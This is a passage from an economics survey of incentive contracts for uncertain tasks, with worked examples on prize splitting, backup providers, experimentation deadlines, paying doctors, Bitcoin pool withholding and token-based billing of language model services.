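When both agents' costs are between 37.50 and 50, the agent with the higher cost may be the one that tries. The agents may also fail to agree on who should try. If this happens when both have a cost of 44, there is an equilibrium in which each tries with probability 0.48. There is then a 27 per cent chance that neither tries, and a 42 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. A single agent offered the same prize would certainly try and would succeed half the time, so inviting a second agent can make success less likely.

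*Crowdsearch* (Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Pitsuwan, 2023) studies larger groups in which each agent knows only its own cost. Its examples include rewards for finding software bugs. The whole prize goes to one successful agent drawn at random, so successful agents get the same pay on average as they would from an equal split. Each agent tries if its cost is below a threshold, and the threshold falls as the payer invites more agents.

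The lower threshold can outweigh the larger number of agents. In one example, most agents have costs close to the prize and every attempt succeeds. The chance that someone succeeds falls slightly, from 31.1 per cent with two agents to 29.2 per cent with four, then rises again. But Gersbach and colleagues show that inviting more agents always helps if the task is hard enough.

Success may remain uncertain however many agents the payer invites. In another example, the prize is 1, attempts succeed half the time and costs are equally likely to be anything from 0.25 to 1.25. Inviting ten agents gives a 48 per cent chance of success and inviting a thousand gives 79 per cent, but it never reaches 80 per cent. Each attempt costs at least 0.25, so the prize can cover only a few, and the average number of agents who try never exceeds about 3.2. If some agents have costs close to zero, the chance of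 success approaches certainty as the payer invites more agents.

For a fixed total, a single prize attracts more attempts than several smaller ones, because an agent can win the second prize only if someone else also succeeds. A single prize may attract more attempts than the payer wants. With two agents, a task worth 2 and a budget of 1, the payer keeps 0.89 on average if it offers one prize of 1, but 0.96 if it offers prizes of 0.75 and 0.25. A single prize of about 0.86 would do equally well, so the gain comes from spending less, which the payer can do by either splitting the prize or reducing it.

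### Giving the same task to several agents

Suppose all the agents attempt the same task, and the payer gains nothing from a second success. Each agent again succeeds half the time, independently of the others, and trying costs 30. The next table gives the smallest shared prize that makes every agent try.

| Agents | Chance that at least one succeeds | Prize needed | Total attempt cost | Task value at which the last agent is worth adding |
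|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 60 | 30 | 60 |
| 2 | 75% | 80 | 60 | 120 |
| 3 | 87.5% | 102.86 | 90 | 240 |
| 4 | 93.8% | 128 | 120 | 480 |

Each extra agent adds half as much reliability as the one before but costs the same. The prize must also rise, because each agent is more likely to share it. If the payer kept the prize at 60 after adding a second agent, each would expect only 22.50 if both tried, so they would not both try.

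The payer could instead pay 60 for every success, including those it has no use for. Two agents would still cost it 60 on average, but neither would have to worry about what the other was doing. The payer's bill could reach 120, though, whereas the shared prize limits it to 80.

If there is time to pass the task to a second agent after the first fails, the chance of success is still 75 per cent, but the average total cost of the attempts falls from 60 to 45.

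### Adding backups as a deadline approaches

Stein, Gerding and colleagues (2011), in *Algorithms and mechanisms for procuring services with uncertain durations using redundancy*, combine the two approaches. In their model, the payer has a deadline and doesn't know how long each provider will take. The payer can start several providers at once and add others later if none has finished.

In their example, a designer must render an image within an hour, and the image is worth $100. An office computer costs $0.60 and takes two hours on average, though the time varies widely. A mainframe costs $60 and takes 1.5 minutes on average. After costs, one office computer alone yields $38.75 on average, and the mainframe alone yields $40. The best plan starts three office computers at once and adds the mainframe after 54.5 minutes if none has finished. This plan yields $82.27 on average, because the designer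 has a 99 per cent chance of getting the image in time and pays for the mainframe only about a quarter of the time.

The gain depends on providers being slow for separate reasons. If the image is hard to render, the office computers will all be slow, and a second one adds nothing. The best plan then starts one office computer, adds the mainframe after 52 minutes and yields $60.02.

Stein and colleagues also ran simulations with randomly generated providers. With 50 providers, independent delays, a short deadline and a valuable task, the best single provider earned the payer 35.8 per cent of the task's value. Plans with backups typically started seven or eight providers and earned 82.7 per cent, an improvement of 130 per cent. When the same difficulty slowed every provider, backups brought no gain in these settings, but they helped in other settings, where faster providers cost more. The improvement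 there averaged about 6 per cent when the deadline was long for the faster providers, and reached 27 per cent in a separate test where tasks were either fairly easy or much harder.

These figures assume that the payer knows every provider's costs and pays no more than that. If costs are private, the payer can use uniform pricing, in which it announces a number k and considers only the k providers that report the lowest costs. It pays every provider it starts the same amount, the (k+1)th-lowest reported cost. Honest reporting is then a dominant strategy, as in a second-price auction. The payer can also pair providers at random, consider only the cheaper of each pair, and pay it the other's reported cost. In a variant called halving, the payer sets aside half the providers, takes the cheapest of them at the second-lowest cost reported in that half, and pairs the rest.

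All three methods pay a provider the same whether or not it meets the deadline. They work only under Stein and colleagues' assumption that a provider, once started, keeps going until it finishes. To stop providers from doing nothing, Stein and colleagues suggest paying them only after they complete the task, even if they finish late.

If providers' speeds are also private, payments have to depend on whether anyone meets the deadline, and Stein and colleagues extend the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism to do this. Suppose a task is worth 200, and two providers, each with a cost of 30 and an even chance of success, must start together. Expected welfare is 90 with both and 70 with only one. If either succeeds, each provider receives the task's value minus the other's cost and the expected welfare without it, or 200 − 30 − 70 = 100. If both fail, each pays 100. On average, a provider gains 20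 by trying and nothing by leaving the work to the other. The payer keeps 50 on average, but could keep 90 with a shared prize of 80 if it knew the costs and chances.

More competition reduces this loss. The next table gives average results across the simulations with independent delays, as percentages of the best welfare achievable with full information.

| Mechanism | Payer's gain | Total welfare |
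|---|---|---|
| Uniform pricing with the best k | 85.8% | 94.4% |
| Random pairs | 76.7% | 86.6% |
| Halving | 77.3% | 88.2% |
| Payment depending on whether anyone meets the deadline | 85.6% | 100% |

Uniform pricing does well only if the payer chooses k well. With a poor choice, its gain fell as low as 25 per cent in some settings. The mechanism in the last row doesn't require the payer to choose k, but it left the payer with comparatively little when there were few providers. With more than twelve providers, the simulations also used a close approximation to the best plan, and this approximation doesn't guarantee honest reports. Limiting the number of backups in advance would restore that guarantee. Farhadi, Chli and Jennings (2023), in *Optimal and Efficient Auctions for the Gradual Procurement of Strategic Service Provider*, later designed auctions for buyers that hire several unreliable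 providers before a deadline.

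## Repeated attempts when nobody knows whether the task can be done

When a company asks a scientist to develop a drug, neither may know whether the drug can work. Each failed attempt is then evidence that the task is impossible. But only the scientist knows whether an attempt took place. If the scientist skips one, the company sees no success and becomes more doubtful, while the scientist stays as hopeful as before. Economists call this problem contracting for experimentation, and the literature on it began with Bergemann and Hege's two papers on financing new ventures (1998 and 2005).

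### Two tries at a doubtful task

Suppose the payer and the agent both think a task has a 50% chance of being feasible. If it is feasible, each try has a 50% chance of success. Each try costs the agent 1, there is time for two tries, and the payer cannot impose fines. Neither side minds waiting. This is a case of the two-period model in *Deadlines in Product Development* (Zhang, 2015).

The first try succeeds with probability 1/4, so a success payment of 4 would be enough if the payer allowed only one try. Out of every four projects, on average, two are impossible, one succeeds on the first try, and one is feasible but fails. After a failed first try, only one of the three remaining projects is feasible, so the belief that the task can be done falls to 1/3. The second try therefore succeeds with probability 1/6, and the payer must offer 6 for success.

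An agent that skipped the first try has learned nothing, so it still gives the second try a 1/4 chance of success. With that payment of 6, its expected profit from the second try is 6/4 − 1 = 0.5. To keep the agent from waiting, the first try must be worth at least as much. If b is the payment for success on the first try, b/4 − 1 must be at least 0.5, so b must be at least 6. If b were 4, the agent would do nothing in the first period and wait for the better offer.

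Zhang calls the extra 0.5 a dynamic rent. If m is the belief that the task is feasible and s is the chance that a try at a feasible task succeeds, the belief after an honest failure is

m′ = m(1 − s)/(1 − ms),

and without discounting the rent is c(m/m′ − 1). In the example, that is 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. An idle agent never succeeds here, so the rent comes entirely from the agent's private knowledge of whether it tried.

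The payer can't avoid the rent by fixing both payments in advance. A second payment below 6 would stop an honest agent from trying again, and one above 6 would make skipping the first try more attractive.

### Why a payer stops too early

The payer can remove the rent by allowing only one try. The next table extends the example to four tries. Each row gives the smallest success payment that makes the agent use every try, when the payment is the same whichever try succeeds.

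| Tries allowed | Belief before the last try | Success payment | Overall chance of success | Rent | Task value at which the payer allows the last try |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 4 | 25% | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 6 | 37.5% | 0.5 | 10 |
| 3 | 1/5 | 10 | 43.8% | 2 | 34 |
| 4 | 1/9 | 18 | 46.9% | 5.5 | 130 |

The last try in each row is worth making if the task's value, V, is at least the success payment in that row. A task worth 30 therefore justifies four tries, but the payer stops after two because each further try would mean paying more for successes that would have come on earlier tries anyway.

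The deadline works only if the agent believes it. With V at 8, the payer expects 1 from a single try and 0.75 from two. But once the first try has failed, the payer would gain (8 − 6)/6 = 0.33 on average by offering 6 for a second, so it would want to extend the deadline. An agent that foresees this will skip the first try. Zhang suggests that companies make deadlines credible by building them into schedules that are hard to change. Lego publishes calendar dates for its development reviews, and Adobe warned the developer of a late component that it would drop the component from a software release. Such threats are hard to believe when the product is very valuable. Boeing, for example, delivered its first 787 more than three years late.

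In Zhang's survey of 105 people with product development experience, most agreed that some products are still worth continuing when the deadline arrives (an average of 3.8 on a five-point scale). That fits the theory, but companies also set deadlines to meet a launch date or coordinate several teams, and those deadlines can end promising work too.

A more capable agent can make an early deadline more attractive to the payer, because its failures are stronger evidence that the task is impossible. Suppose a try at a feasible task succeeds 80 per cent of the time instead of 50. After one failure, the believed probability that the task is feasible drops to 1/6, the payment needed for two tries is 7.5, and the rent is 2. The payer then allows a second try only if V is at least 32.5. If V is 20, the payer would give the less capable agent two tries and the more capable agent one.

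The payer could also avoid the rent by hiring a new agent for the second try, paying the first agent 4 for a success and the second agent 6. The first agent then gains nothing from delay, and the payer saves 0.5 on average, before the cost of finding a replacement. The rent also shrinks if agents learn by doing. If an agent's second try at a feasible task succeeds three quarters of the time, the second payment falls to 4. An agent that skipped the first try would lack this experience and would only break even at that payment, so there is no rent.

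### When the payer cannot promise to stop

A payer that can't commit to a deadline may slow the project down instead. *Incentives for Experimenting Agents* (Hörner and Samuelson, 2009) studies a payer that funds an agent's experiments one at a time and can't commit to future decisions. The more the agent expects to earn after a failure, the more the payer must offer to motivate it now, so the payer may deliberately delay the next round of funding.

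In the two-try example, suppose the delay is long enough that the agent values money from the second try at half its face value. Skipping the first try is then worth 0.25, and the first success payment falls from 6 to 5. The delay wastes time, but the payer doesn't have to abandon the second try. Hörner and Samuelson also find equilibria that are better for the payer, in which the agent does as much work as possible early and both sides then switch to the worst outcome that could follow. Because the agent expects this bad ending, it has no reason to wait.

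Bergemann and Hege (2005) reached the opposite conclusion about delay. In their model, as Zhang describes it, an entrepreneur proposes the terms and the investor accepts if it expects to break even. Suppose success is worth 12, the beliefs are the same as before, and each try requires 1 from the investor, which the entrepreneur could pocket instead. To break even, the investor must receive 4 if the first try succeeds, which leaves the entrepreneur 8. If the first try fails, the investor must receive 6 from a success on the second, which leaves the entrepreneur 6.

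An honest entrepreneur expects 2.75 over the two rounds. One who pockets the first round's money and works in the second expects 1 + 6/4 = 2.5. If the investor had stayed as hopeful as the entrepreneur, it would have asked for only 4 again, and the entrepreneur would have expected 3 from pocketing the money. The investor's mistaken pessimism therefore makes cheating less profitable, whereas the payer's pessimism in Zhang's model leads to a higher bonus for the agent, because a different side makes the offer. Funding still ends too early in Bergemann and Hege's model, even if the investor can see how the entrepreneur uses the money. Zhang attributes this to both sides giving up other uses of their funds, which means continuing must have a higher expected return to be worthwhile.

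### Agents who know how able they are

The payer in these examples cannot charge the agent. If it could, and only the agent's effort were hidden, it could sell the project to the agent, as it would with a single attempt. With V = 8 and two attempts allowed, the price would be 1.25.

*Optimal Contracts for Experimentation* (Halac, Kartik and Liu, 2016) studies the case where the agent also knows its own ability and the payer does not. In its model, the agent can pay fees and fines, and the payer can commit to a contract. Hidden effort and hidden ability cause a loss only in combination. If the payer could see effort, it could pay the cost of each try, and hidden ability would do no harm. When both are hidden, the more able agent works for the efficient number of periods, but the payer usually stops the less able agent too soon.

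To see why, suppose V is 8 and a try at a feasible task succeeds 60 per cent of the time for an able agent and 50 per cent of the time for a less able one. Both should try twice. The payer can get two tries from the less able agent by charging it 0.5 in advance and paying 6 for success, which leaves it with an expected gain of zero. An able agent that took the same contract would have an expected gain of 0.32, so its own contract must give it at least that much.

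If the payer offers less able agents only one try, with a success payment of 4 and no fee, an able agent who took that contract would gain only 0.2. The payer saves 0.12 on each able agent but loses the 0.25 that each less able agent's second try would have added. The payer therefore gains by cutting the second try if more than about 68 per cent of agents are able. Above 83 per cent, the payer does best to hire only able agents, who then keep no rent. *Clarifications for "Optimal Contracts for Experimentation"* (Halac, Kartik and Liu, 2017) added this qualification.

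Keeping less able agents from taking the contract meant for able agents costs the payer nothing, because the payer can attach a fine for failure so large that only an able agent would risk it. This works only if agents have enough money to pay the fine. When the payer cannot impose fines, Halac and colleagues find that both able and less able agents keep a rent.

### Rising and falling bonuses

Without discounting, the success payments in the two-try example are 6 and 6. If both sides value money one period later at 90 per cent of its value today, they become 5.8 and 6, and with three tries they are 9.04, 9.6 and 10. The first payment can be lower because an agent that delays also has to wait for its money. The general rule, which Halac and colleagues derive for the less able agent's contract, is

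bₜ = (1 − δ)c/pₜ + δbₜ₊₁,

where δ is the value today of 1 paid next period and pₜ is the chance that try t succeeds after honest failures. The last payment is c/p for the last try. Rewarding late success more than early success seems perverse, but an agent that has failed several times has less reason to hope and needs a larger prize to continue.

Halac and colleagues apply this to contract farming, in which a company sells farmers new seeds and promises to buy the crop at prices fixed in advance. They also discuss an experiment in Zambia that rewarded farmers for trees that survived a year. By the end of the year, 35 per cent of the farmers who had paid for the trees had none left. Farmers received the reward only at that point, so the experiment did not test whether rewards that rose over time would have kept more of them trying.

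Green and Taylor (2016), in *Breakthroughs, Deadlines, and Self-Reported Progress*, recommend rewards that fall over time. In their model everyone knows that the project is feasible, so a failure is not evidence that it can't be done. The payer funds the work until it succeeds or the payer ends it, and the agent can divert the money for its own benefit. Suppose one breakthrough completes the project and is worth 9, and an agent who works makes a breakthrough once a year on average. Funding costs 1 a year, all of which the agent could divert. The best contract then sets a deadline of about 2.1 years and pays 3.08 for immediate success, falling to 1 for success just before the deadline.

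The reward falls because success ends the funding. An agent that succeeds on the first day gives up 2.1 years of money it could have diverted, and the payer must compensate it for that. The deadline limits this cost, but it also causes 12.5 per cent of projects to fail when continuing would have been worthwhile.

Both features matter for this result. If the project were certainly feasible and idleness only saved the agent the cost of effort, the payer could offer c/p for success in every period, and the agent would gain nothing from delay. Green and Taylor note that the payer would then need no deadline. A research grant for a doubtful project has features of both models, so one can't tell from the theory whether rewards should rise or fall without knowing whether doubt or diverted funding is the larger problem.

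### Asking the agent about progress

Green and Taylor mainly ask whether a payer should request progress reports it cannot check. In their model, the project needs two breakthroughs, and only the agent sees the first. With a single fixed deadline, an agent that still hasn't made the first breakthrough near the end has almost no chance of making both, so it stops working and diverts the money. The payer would like to cancel the project at that point, but agents won't admit to a lack of progress if admitting it always leads to cancellation.

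Their solution is a soft deadline. With the same figures as before, it works as follows:

1. The payer funds the project for 21 months without asking for any report.
2. If the project is still unfinished, the payer asks whether the agent has made the first breakthrough. An agent that says yes gets 16 more months to finish.
3. An agent that says no goes on probation. The payer cancels the project at a random time, with the same chance of cancellation each day, after 16 months on average.
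4. An agent that reports a breakthrough during probation gets 16 months from that date.

An agent without a breakthrough gains nothing by falsely claiming one, because 16 months of diverted money are worth exactly as much to it as honest work on probation. The payer can't give successful agents a longer extension, because the others would then be tempted to lie to get it. Random cancellation keeps the agent's prospects the same from day to day, so working never becomes hopeless. About 81 per cent of projects succeed under this contract.

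The payer can gain by making reports slightly costly to submit, but it loses by keeping the agent from learning about its own progress. Feng, Westerfield and colleagues find that setbacks late in a project can lead the payer to choose at random between cancelling and extending it. A project may then run far over schedule and still end in cancellation. A payer that can't commit to a random choice gives the agent more time.

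Green and Taylor point to grant agencies' vague warnings that researchers may lose funding if their progress reports are late. These warnings resemble a soft deadline more than a fixed one. Green and Taylor know of no funder that openly uses random cancellation.

### Evidence that only the agent sees

Long before succeeding, a scientist may find encouraging evidence, such as a test result that nobody else can interpret. Li (2026), in *Contracting for Experimentation with Private Findings*, studies whether the payer should base pay on reports of such findings. In the model, a good project is more likely to succeed than a bad one, and a finding proves that the project is good.

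In Li's example, each period of work costs 1, success is worth 8 and the project is good with probability 3/4. Work leads to success half the time on a good project and one time in ten on a bad one. A good project also has a one in ten chance of producing a finding each period. The payer cannot impose fines, and there is no discounting. The table lists the best success payments.

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 onwards |
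|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payer sees findings: no finding yet | 3.68 | 3.68 | 3.68 | Work stops |
| Payer sees findings: after a finding | – | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Only the agent sees findings | 3.57 | 3.61 | 3.68 | 2 |

An agent with a finding knows that each try has an even chance of success, so a payment of 2 covers its cost. But if only the agent sees findings, the first contract gives it a reason to hide a finding and keep working for 3.68. The payer then does best to announce the payments in the last row and ask for no reports. From period 4, an agent without a finding stops, because it expects only about 0.42 from a try that costs 1, while an agent with a finding continues until it succeeds.

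Payments rise over the first three periods even though neither side discounts the future. An early finding lets the agent work for the remaining high payments with a better chance of success than it had expected, and this prospect gives it a reason to work. The prospect is worth less as the third period approaches, so the success payment has to rise to compensate.

Hard evidence would not help the payer. Li proves that the same payments remain best even if the agent cannot fake a finding, because the agent can still hide a real one. In this example, the privacy of findings raises the agent's rent by only about 0.002 and lowers the payer's profit by less than 0.1 per cent. It costs the payer nothing if a bad project can never succeed, as in the two-try example.

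More frequent findings can leave both sides worse off. In another of Li's examples, a good project's chance of producing a finding each period rises from 35 to 40 per cent. This makes an agent that works and finds nothing become pessimistic sooner. A long research stage is then more expensive, so the payer cuts it from three periods to two. The agent's average gain falls from 0.25 to 0.08, and the payer's falls slightly, from 2.245 to 2.240.

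Li compares these contracts with grants from the US National Institutes of Health, which uses annual reports to decide whether to continue a project but generally fixes each year's amount in advance. Green and Taylor's payer needs reports because it loses money while it funds an idle agent, but Li's payer can leave its offer of 2 open indefinitely because an agent that stops working costs it nothing. Green and Taylor's assumption seems more realistic when the payer covers running costs, as a grant agency does.

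### What the payer gains from seeing an intermediate stage

Sometimes the payer can check a project's state for itself partway through. *The Power of Information for Intermediate States in Contract Design* (Zhang and Fang, 2026) compares two ways to use this information. The payer can add a payment if the project reaches a good intermediate state, or it can end the project if it reaches a bad one, in which case neither side gets anything.

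An intermediate payment helps only if the state depends on the agent's earlier choice, because paying for a good state that is determined by luck alone does not change the agent's behaviour. Ending the project can help even when the state is determined by luck, because the payer avoids continuing from states that are likely to turn out badly. Neither method helps if the payer can already tell from the final result which intermediate state the project passed through. When the payer can infer the agent's first action from the state, both methods can beat a contract based only on the final result, and neither is always better than the other.

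In one example, a student's finished program is worth 5 to a teacher. Early work costs the student 1.8 and gives a 90 per cent chance of passing a mid-term presentation, after which success is certain. Without early work the student fails the presentation, but the program still has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding with no further effort. If the teacher pays only for the finished program, the payment must be at least 2.22 to get the student to start early, and the teacher keeps 2.53 on average. If the teacher pays 2 only for passing the presentation, the teacher keeps 2.75 on average. Paying for the presentation is better because the teacher then never pays a student who did no early work, even if that student's program succeeds.

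## Paying for evidence that an attempt was made

The teacher who pays for a mid-term presentation is buying evidence of work, since the presentation has no value of its own. Such evidence can reduce the agent's rent and the extra pay it needs for bearing risk. A payer that saw effort directly could avoid both, but most payers have only imperfect evidence, such as an inspector's report or a record of hours worked.

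### What imperfect evidence is worth

In the earlier example, the contractor's attempt costs 60, and its project succeeds with probability 0.9 if it tries and 0.3 if it does not. Suppose an inspector visits and reports whether the contractor is working. The chance of a favourable report is 0.9 if the contractor tries and 0.1 if it does not, whatever happens to the project later. The payer can pay for success, for a favourable report, or only when it gets both.

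| What the payer pays for | Chance if the agent tries | Chance if it does not | Smallest payment | Average pay | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.9 | 0.3 | 100 | 90 | 30 |
| Favourable report | 0.9 | 0.1 | 75 | 67.50 | 7.50 |
| Both | 0.81 | 0.03 | 76.92 | 62.31 | 2.31 |

The inspection is therefore worth up to 27.69 to the payer. It would be worth nothing if the project could succeed only with an attempt, because a success payment would then leave this risk-neutral contractor no rent for the inspection to remove.

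Evidence of effort also reduces the cost of risk. The agent with square-root utility and a one-in-ten chance of success needed a prize of 900, which cost the payer 90 on average. If the payer rewards a favourable report instead, a payment of 14.06 is enough and costs 12.66 on average. Holmstrom showed in a 1979 article that when the agent is risk-averse, the payer can gain from any signal, however noisy, that gives information about effort beyond what the result reveals.

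Jeong, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Hazard in LTI Dynamics*, study evidence that arrives as a stream of measurements. In one example, a health insurer wants a patient to exercise but sees only weekly weigh-ins. They prove that, with two levels of payment, the payer should make the higher one when the likelihood ratio of the measurements is high enough. Their contracts can include fines. For the inspector's report and a risk-neutral contractor, their formulas give a payment of 67.50 after a favourable report and a fine of 7.50 after an unfavourable one, which leaves the contractor no rent.

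These calculations assume that the contractor can influence the report only by working. Suppose it can also stage a busy-looking site for 10, and that staging gets a favourable report as often as real work does. If the payer rewards the report alone, the contractor earns 57.50 on average by staging and 7.50 by working. If the payer also requires success, it must raise the payment to 92.59 to make real work as attractive as staging, and the rent rises to 15. The evidence saves the payer less as staging gets cheaper, and if staging is free, the rent returns to 30, the same as without an inspector.

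### Refunding costs and adding a small bonus

Porter and colleagues consider a payer with much better evidence, which learns every agent's actual cost once the work is over. They adapt an earlier mechanism by Nisan and Ronen that pays each agent a compensation and a bonus:

payment = actual cost + χ × (value of completed tasks − everyone's actual costs).

The payer sets χ, a small positive share, for each agent in advance. It uses the agents' reports only to choose the assignment.

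The refund cancels the agent's cost, so the agent gains only the bonus, which is a fixed share of total welfare. As in the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, the agent therefore wants the payer to find the best assignment, and its best choice is to report honestly if the others do. The expected bonus is never negative, because the payer can always assign nothing. The payer keeps the share of expected welfare it has not promised to the agents.

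The argument also holds when tasks are valuable only together or when one task must wait for another. On the parcel route where the payer lost 2.5 on average, a χ of 0.01 for each carrier would let the payer keep 98 per cent of the expected welfare of 3.5.

Small shares also limit what the agents can lose. Suppose a task is worth 300, an attempt costs 100 and the chance of success is 0.8. With χ at 0.01, the agent gains 2 after a success and loses 1 after a failure.

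The same small share gives the agent very little incentive to try. Trying adds 0.8 × 300 − 100 = 140 to expected welfare, of which the agent receives 1.4. If it doesn't try, it gets no refund or bonus. A loss of just over 1.4 that the payer fails to measure, such as an evening's sleep, is therefore enough to stop an attempt worth almost 140.

Small shares also encourage agents to overstate their costs. An agent that overbills by 10 receives 10 more in refunds and loses only 10χ in bonus.

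| Share χ | Agent's gain from trying | Payer's average gain | Agent's gain from a false 10 on the bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.40 | 138.60 | 9.90 |
| 0.1 | 14 | 126 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 70 | 70 | 5 |

When χ is 0.01, an agent that could forge receipts for the whole attempt would collect 99 without working. An agent with genuine receipts could still spend 10 on a tool that it does not need for the job but can keep afterwards, and this would cost it only 0.10. Porter and colleagues prove that the payer can keep almost all the welfare by making χ small enough, but their result holds only if the payer measures costs almost perfectly. A payer that doubts its measurements should choose a larger χ.

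In the basic version, agents without a task also receive the bonus, so a hundred agents with a χ of 0.01 each would take all the welfare. Porter and colleagues suggest subtracting the welfare available without the agent before applying χ, so that an agent without a task receives nothing on average. In the SingleTask example, the contractor raises expected welfare from 110 to 129, so it would expect a bonus of 0.19 instead of 19. Its loss after a failure would shrink in the same proportion, from 170 to 1.70. But an unmeasured cost of 0.20 would then make it refuse the task.

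### Paying doctors for care or for outcomes

*Different Strokes for Different Folks* (Mohanan, Donato and colleagues, 2019) reports a field experiment that compared paying doctors for what they did with paying them for how their patients fared. It studied private doctors who delivered babies in rural Karnataka, India, between 2012 and 2014. The researchers randomly assigned the doctors to three groups and analysed 135 of them. Of these, 38 had contracts that paid for inputs, meaning care that followed World Health Organization guidelines, 53 had contracts that paid for good health outcomes, and 44 received the same guidelines but no performance pay.

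Doctors in both paid groups could earn up to about 150,000 rupees, slightly more than 15 per cent of a specialist's annual salary, and could not lose money. An input contract paid, for example, 750 rupees for each percentage point a doctor scored above 65 per cent on care during childbirth. An outcome contract paid 850 rupees for each percentage point that the rate of heavy bleeding after birth was below 35 per cent. It also rewarded low rates of infection and pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition involving high blood pressure, and paid 15,000 rupees if no newborn died.

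Mohanan and colleagues interviewed 2,895 mothers, mostly within three weeks of the birth, rather than relying on the doctors' own records. They had tested the interview questions by having nurses observe 150 deliveries. They also surveyed households near the clinics for signs that doctors were turning risky patients away, and found none.

| | Input contracts | Outcome contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in heavy bleeding, from 36.5% in the unpaid group | 8.4 points | 7.4 points |
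| Average performance pay | 13,850 rupees | 56,812 rupees |

The difference between the two reductions was not statistically significant, and neither contract significantly changed the other three health outcomes. Paying for outcomes therefore cost four times as much for about the same benefit.

Mohanan and colleagues suggest that the extra money may partly have compensated doctors for risk. But they chose the rates to fit a budget, without knowing how much doctors would need, and they warn that a less generous outcome contract might have worked just as well. Another explanation is that the payer was rewarding good results that would mostly have happened anyway, as with a project that may succeed without an attempt. Under the payment formula, even a doctor with no cases of heavy bleeding could earn only 29,750 rupees for that outcome. On average, at least 27,000 rupees per doctor must therefore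 have come from the three outcomes that did not measurably improve.

Input contracts make doctors rely on the payer's knowledge, while outcome contracts let them use their own. The 2019 results fit this. Under outcome contracts, patients of doctors with advanced training in obstetrics had bleeding rates 9 percentage points lower than patients of less qualified doctors, and the better-trained doctors more often reported trying new methods. Under input contracts, qualifications made no difference. But the evidence on skill is weaker than the main result, and the journal version, *Different Strokes for Different Folks?* (2021), concludes only that better-qualified doctors "may have performed better" under outcome contracts.

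It is less clear how the input contracts worked. They paid doctors for five broad measures of care, but none of these improved significantly in that group. Doctors in both paid groups were about 7 percentage points more likely to stock drugs that prevent bleeding, which may explain the benefit.

Outcome pay may also have led doctors to put less effort into newborn care. Doctors with outcome contracts gave mothers less advice on caring for their babies, while those with input contracts did not. Before the contracts began, about 35 per cent of doctors named newborn deaths as the hardest of the four outcomes to improve. An outcome contract gives doctors little reason to provide care they believe will not change the result, whereas an input contract pays for it anyway.

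### Partial results that prove work

Bitcoin mining produces evidence of effort that is almost impossible to fake. Bitcoin is a digital currency that records transactions in batches called blocks. Computers called miners compete to add the next block by running its data through a scrambling function, changing the data slightly each time, until the output is a low enough number. Each try has the same tiny chance of success, and only the miner that adds the block receives the reward.

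In *Analysis of Bitcoin Pooled Mining Reward Systems*, Rosenfeld (2011) gives the example of a miner who runs a fast computer for a day. The miner earns 0.595 bitcoins on average but has only a 1.18 per cent chance of earning anything. Miners therefore form pools and divide the rewards.

A pool measures each member's work by counting shares, which are outputs low enough to meet a much easier target. Looking for a block also produces shares, and there is no other way to find them. If one share in D is also a valid block and a block earns B, each share is worth B/D on average. The miner in the example would find about 20,000 shares a day, so its daily income would vary by less than 1 per cent if the pool paid a fixed amount for each.

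Even with such good evidence, miners can exploit the payment rule. The simplest rule divides each block's reward in proportion to the shares found since the previous block. The longer a pool takes to find a block, the less each share earns, so miners earn most by working for a pool just after it has found a block and then moving to another. Rosenfeld calculates that they should leave once the pool has collected 43.5 per cent of D shares. In the worst case, members who stay could lose 43 per cent of their fair income.

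In *Incentive Compatibility of Bitcoin Mining Pool Reward Functions*, Schrijvers, Bonneau and colleagues found a second problem, which arises even if miners cannot switch pools. Suppose a miner has half the pool's computing power but has found only 2 of the first 10 shares, and its second share is a valid block. If it reports the block at once, it gets 20 per cent of the reward. If it waits for one more share, which is as likely to be its own as someone else's, it can expect 2.5/11, or 22.7 per cent. The delay costs it very little when D is large.

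A fixed payment per share removes both problems, but the operator then bears all the risk. By Rosenfeld's formula, an operator that charges a 5 per cent fee and accepts a one-in-a-thousand chance of bankruptcy needs reserves equal to 69 block rewards. Schrijvers and colleagues propose a compromise. If the pool finds a block within D shares, each share earns B/D and the finder gets the rest. If the search takes longer, the pool divides the reward in proportion to shares. Miners then have no reason to delay reporting a block, and the pool never pays out more than it receives.

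Shares prove that a miner searched, but the miner can submit ordinary shares, collect its pay and discard any valid block it finds. Under a fixed payment per share, discarding blocks costs the miner almost nothing. If the miner has a tenth of the pool's power and the operator's fee is 3 per cent, the operator loses an average of 7 per cent of the value of every share it pays for. *The Miner's Dilemma* (2014) analyses pools that attack each other in this way by sending some of their miners to join a rival.

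An unsuccessful search leaves no trace that anyone can check, as Lerner (2026) points out in *APoW*, so withholding is hard to detect. The miner in Rosenfeld's example finds a block every 84 days on average. An honest miner of this size has a 5 per cent chance of finding none in 252 days, so even eight months without a block is only moderate evidence of cheating.

Pools could test miners with work that contains a known solution, but miners can often recognise the test. Rosenfeld prefers changing Bitcoin so that only the pool operator can tell which shares are blocks, because miners could then not withhold them selectively. Lerner proposes that miners record which numbers they have tried. A second miner would then search a random part of that range again, testing each output for both the old block and a new one. If the second miner found a block that the first should have reported, the pool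 would have proof of withholding. The audit would not waste the computing power of the second miner, who would also be searching for a new block. Both proposals would require the whole Bitcoin network to change its rules, although Lerner argues that pools could use a limited form of auditing without this.

### Paying for tokens

A token is a short piece of text that a language model reads or writes. A token count resembles a count of mining shares but is much weaker evidence of an attempt, because a model can produce tokens without getting closer to a solution. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) notes that payment per token can reward wordiness, while a flat subscription can reward cheaper, lower-quality work.

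The customer may also be unable to check the token count. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and most large providers bill for this text but show the customer only a summary. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) quotes OpenAI's documentation, which states that the company bills hidden reasoning tokens as output. A dishonest provider could report tokens that never existed. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) warns that a provider could also add hidden tokens that do not improve the answer.

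A provider can overcharge even for visible text, because the same words can be split into tokens in several ways and the provider reports the split. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) proves that the provider has no reason to misreport the split only if the price of each token is proportional to its number of characters. Pricing by character does not help with hidden text, because the customer cannot count its characters either.

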